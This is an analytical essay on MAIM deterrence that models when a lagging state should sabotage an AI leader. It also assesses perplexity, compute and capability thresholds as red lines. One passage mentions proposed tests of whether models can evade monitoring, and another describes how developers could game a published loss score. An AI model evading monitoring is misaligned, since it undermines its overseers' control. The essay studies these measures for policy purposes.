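Spies can sometimes learn a leader's hidden position in the race because the leader knows it, but they cannot learn where the threshold is if the leader has not found it either.

### A threshold that nobody can place

Suppose the laggard in the points race needs two steps and the leader seems to need two as well. But with probability q the leader's next step is decisive, and neither player will find out until the leader takes it. The laggard can strike once, at cost c, to push the leader back one step.

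If the laggard strikes at once, the race moves to (2,2) if the next step would have been decisive and to (3,2) if not. The laggard can expect

q × 0.5V + (1 − q) × 0.6875V − c

If it waits and the next step is decisive, it has to win two rounds in a row, which happens a quarter of the time. If the next step is not decisive, it can still strike at the leader's last step. It then wins 68.75% of the time, as it would by striking at once, but pays for the strike only three times in four. Waiting is therefore worth

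q × 0.25V + (1 − q) × (0.6875V − 0.75c)

Striking at once is better when

c < qV / (1 + 3q)

The table gives this cut-off for a prize of 100. The last column shows how often an immediate strike would hit a leader that was still two steps from winning.

| Chance that the next step is decisive | Highest cost at which the laggard strikes at once | Share of immediate strikes that come too early |
|---|---|---|
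| 5% | 4.3 | 95% |
| 20% | 12.5 | 80% |
| 50% | 20 | 50% |
| 100% | 25 | 0% |

Uncertainty about the threshold makes the laggard sabotage earlier. If it were sure that the leader needed two more steps, it would wait, however low the cost of striking. If there is a 20% chance that the leader's next step is decisive, it strikes at once at any cost below 12.5. There is then an 80% chance that it could have waited, and in a quarter of those cases it would have finished the race without striking at all.

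At a cost of 14, the laggard strikes at once if q is above 24%. The threshold was higher, at 39%, in the earlier example of a leader that may have hidden a step, because the laggard would learn the truth after one round, whereas here it gets no warning before the decisive step.

If q is 30% and the strike costs 14, learning where the threshold lies would be worth about 2.5 to the laggard. A leader far from the threshold would also benefit from research showing this, which could prevent an early strike.

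The leader may also have passed the threshold already without anybody noticing. Suppose it seems to have one step left and the laggard needs two. A strike raises the laggard's chance of winning by 25 percentage points if the race is still open, and by nothing if it is over. If the strike costs the equivalent of 14 percentage points, it is no longer worthwhile once the laggard puts the chance that the race is over above 44%. Uncertainty about the threshold can lead a laggard to act sooner at first and to give up later.

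### A growing advantage with no finish

AI may have no decisive step. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a personal review of the debate about MAIM, argues that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the gap in capabilities is what matters. A leader might then gain a little more income, military strength or research speed each month, with no finish line.

Suppose a leader's advance will reduce its rival's payoff by 60 in total, in 30 steps of 2 each. The rival can end the advance at any time by starting a conflict that reduces its own payoff by 20. If it does so at the outset, it avoids the whole loss of 60 and is 40 better off. Each step it waits reduces this gain by 2, so after 20 steps a conflict is no longer worthwhile. Acting immediately is best, but the rival loses only 2 by waiting one step, so even a minor reason for delay is enough to make it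 wait.

One such reason is that the advance may stall on its own. If there is more than a 10% chance of this after each step, the rival does better to wait. It loses 2 from another step, but waiting saves it more than 2 on average because it avoids the conflict if the advance stalls. The comparison is the same at every step, so the rival never fights, even if the advance never stalls and it loses the whole 60. Tolerating small steps that add up to a large loss can therefore be a reasonable gamble rather than a result of weakness or inattention.

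A rival that will not risk a major conflict may still sabotage the leader steadily on a small scale. In the general version of Gürtler and Münster's model, all sabotage happens in the last stage because only the final position matters. Without a last stage, this reason for waiting disappears. The rival may also have a reason to spread the damage out. If the cost of sabotage in any month is the square of the amount, 12 units in one month cost 144, while one unit a month for a year costs 12. Costs could plausibly rise this steeply, since a large attack is harder to hide and more likely to bring retaliation. But early damage holds the leader back for longer, so a saboteur who expects large losses soon would still prefer to do more at the start.

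The war games about superintelligence described earlier followed this pattern, though MIRI acknowledges in its essay that they are a limited sample. A contest of this kind could use up a lot of resources. Deng and colleagues found that players can use up resources worth almost as much as the prize when the leader has to keep defending its position.

The two sides could also agree on a line, even an arbitrary one. Navies know that territorial waters end 12 nautical miles from the coast, though nothing about the sea changes there. Game theorists call such a line a focal point because each side treats it as important when it expects the other to do so.

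Even an arbitrary line has to come early, while the leader's advance still looks harmless, because the rival's threat to fight is credible only if it has enough left to lose. In the example with 30 steps, the rival loses only 2 from the crossing itself, so it would fight only to prevent the steps that follow. If the line comes after the fifth step, the rival would lose 50 from the remaining 25 steps, so it can credibly threaten to start a conflict in which it would lose 20. If the line comes after the 25th step, the rival has only 10 left to lose, and the threat is not credible.

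### The objections to MAIM's red line

MAIM requires states to know which AI projects would provoke sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and judge that MAIM lacks four of them. The first missing feature is a clear event to respond to. A nuclear power can tolerate a rival's missiles because it needs to retaliate only if the rival launches them. AI development has no equivalent of a launch, so if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence, China would have to decide how much progress was too much.

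The other missing features are visible attacks, attackers the victim can identify, and a shared understanding of the rules. A rival may not see a hidden project, and even if it sees a data centre, it may misjudge what the AI inside can do. Wildeford and Delaney regard the remaining three features as uncertain: whether a state could still retaliate after being attacked, whether its retaliation would work, and whether people would keep control of the technology.

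The contrast with nuclear weapons is less sharp for countries that do not yet have them. Wildeford and Delaney say that those countries also face a clear red line, which is building a bomb. But Iran had uranium close to weapons grade while American intelligence maintained that it was not building a bomb. States disagreed about whether to attack a programme that had crossed no agreed line, which is the situation Wildeford and Delaney expect with AI.

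MIRI's essay sets out seven conditions for deterrence, and the first three concern the red line. The table summarises how the essay applies them to MAIM.

| Condition | MIRI's assessment |
|---|---|
| A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line | Doubtful, because general progress, for example in programming, also improves a model's ability to do AI research |
| Rivals can monitor the line | Doubtful, because AI speeds up research gradually and models can improve after training |
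| Rivals can communicate the line clearly | *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define it precisely |
| The threatened sabotage is possible | It would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| The state making the threat is willing to act | Uncertain for open attacks, though gradual escalation could demonstrate resolve |
| The threat outweighs what the other side could gain | Doubtful, if the gain is world dominance and the threat is only a delay |
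| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Unclear, because great uncertainty could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

Monitoring is hard because even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and a foreign government has to make that judgement from a distance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because the state needs the information from inspections to know when to make the threat. The state could instead make a threat unrelated to AI, but the essay says this appears unprecedented and that states resist blackmail.

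Dan Hendrycks replied to Wildeford and Delaney that fully automated AI research could serve as the red line, and that he expects this phase to last long enough for rivals to respond. He added that states could revise their red lines over time and discuss them through official and unofficial channels.

A developer can easily approach this line without crossing it because of the word "fully". Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. AI agents had taken over so much technical support that several teams no longer held office hours for it. OpenAI stressed that people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. A developer could truthfully say the same at almost any level of automation, as long as it kept a few people in charge.

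Another defender of MAIM, replying to the same article, emphasized the gap between countries. If the gap is sure to stay small, neither side has much reason to attack, and missing a red line matters less. Automated research can turn a short lead into a large difference in capability, so attempting it amounts to a bid for dominance. This explains why states would care more about automation than about other kinds of progress. But a gap is harder to observe than an activity, because a state has to measure both sides. The gap could also widen because the laggard slowed down, and the leader would then have crossed the line without doing anything new.

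Delaney's review includes a different defence, that an unclear line can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. Gradual escalation could also show the leader where the line is.

An example shows the drawback of this ambiguity. Suppose the leader gains 2.5 from each step and would lose 60 from a strike. The chance of provoking a strike is 1% at the first step, 2% at the second and so on. The fifth step carries an expected loss of 3, which exceeds its gain, so the leader stops after four. If the leader knew that its rival would tolerate exactly ten steps, it would take all ten. The leader therefore stops earlier when the line is unclear, but there is a chance of nearly 10% that one of its four steps provokes a strike.

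### Perplexity as a limit

AI developers have started to look for a number that could mark such a line. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers by the perplexity of their models, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm, which researchers also call the loss, is

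log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The perplexity score describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that he expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

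In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

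In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. A limit on perplexity, unlike one on computing power, accounts for better training methods, which let a developer build a stronger model with the same computers.

However, scores from different developers are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, they score 0.90 and 0.72. Developers could correct for this by measuring the loss per character, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would not be difficult.

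On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out a more basic problem, which is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed work on shared measures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

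| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. A limit on loss alone could also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

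In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov uses 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. At those rates, a 20-point gain would take about three years under the limit instead of one and a half. Ivanov does not assume that the leading companies' private models follow the same trend. If the limit led developers to put more resources into later training, progress would slow by less.

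Developers could also use the time to find better methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that a limit on trained models lets this knowledge accumulate. A developer that had waited at the limit for a year might advance very quickly once it was free to continue, or once a rival stole its methods and the agreement collapsed. He would therefore rather restrict computing power or delay the use of new models.

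Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check these measures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants developers to track AI's share of the work of building new models.

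### Whether a limit could also be a trigger

OpenAI and Anthropic propose these measures to help developers pace themselves. None of the proposals described here involves using them to decide when to sabotage a rival. A state that wanted a red line for MAIM might still adopt a number the companies had already agreed on, because it would be an obvious focal point.

Errors in a threshold matter much more when it triggers an attack than when it sets a voluntary limit. Developers who set their own limit in the wrong place lose time or take a risk they meant to avoid. A state that attacked any project with a log-perplexity below 0.89 would have struck the developer of GPT-4.5 and ignored o3. Attacking a project that hasn't crossed the line and missing one that has both weaken deterrence, since a state holds back only if it is much more likely to be attacked after crossing the line than before.

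A rival can learn from a published score how far the leader has come, but however precise the score is, the rival still has to guess whether the next improvement will be decisive. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

Publishing the score can also make the leader a target. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. If a low score could provoke sabotage, the balance would be different, and developers would have reason to stop publishing or to make their models look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some of the text it is supposed to predict, but it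 could be arbitrarily capable. Less obvious tricks might be hard for an outsider to detect, especially if the developer never releases the pretrained model.

Computing power is easier to observe, since large data centres need many chips and a lot of electricity, but it is becoming a poorer guide to capability. Epoch AI notes that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, whereas developers now also gain a great deal from later training and from data that other models generate. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed using fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A 2023 US executive order had set that figure as the threshold for reporting a model to the government. A state that used the same threshold as a trigger for sabotage would have missed most of the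 2026 Claude models.

Developers' own safety thresholds come closer to what MAIM's supporters fear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as one of three categories of dangerous capability and sets thresholds for it. Kaplan's estimate of how much AI speeds up research would serve a similar purpose. Both depend on information and judgements from inside the company. Even a company's statements can leave it unclear whether a threshold has been reached, as Google DeepMind's did in October and November 2026. A foreign government would also have to trust whoever did the measuring.

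A noisy measure may be a better reason to inspect a project than to attack it. Suppose 5% of leading projects are one step from a decisive advance, and a measure flags 80% of those and 20% of the others. Only 17% of the flagged projects are then that close. In the points race with an unknown threshold, increasing q from 5% to 17% raises the highest cost at which an immediate strike is worthwhile from 4.3 to 11.4. A strike that costs 14 is still a mistake, but asking for an inspection may be worthwhile.

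If a second independent and equally accurate measure flagged the same project, q would rise to 46% and the cut-off to 19, and the laggard would strike. Real measures are not independent, because better pretraining tends to raise capability scores as well. A state that treated two related warnings as independent evidence would overestimate the danger and attack too readily.
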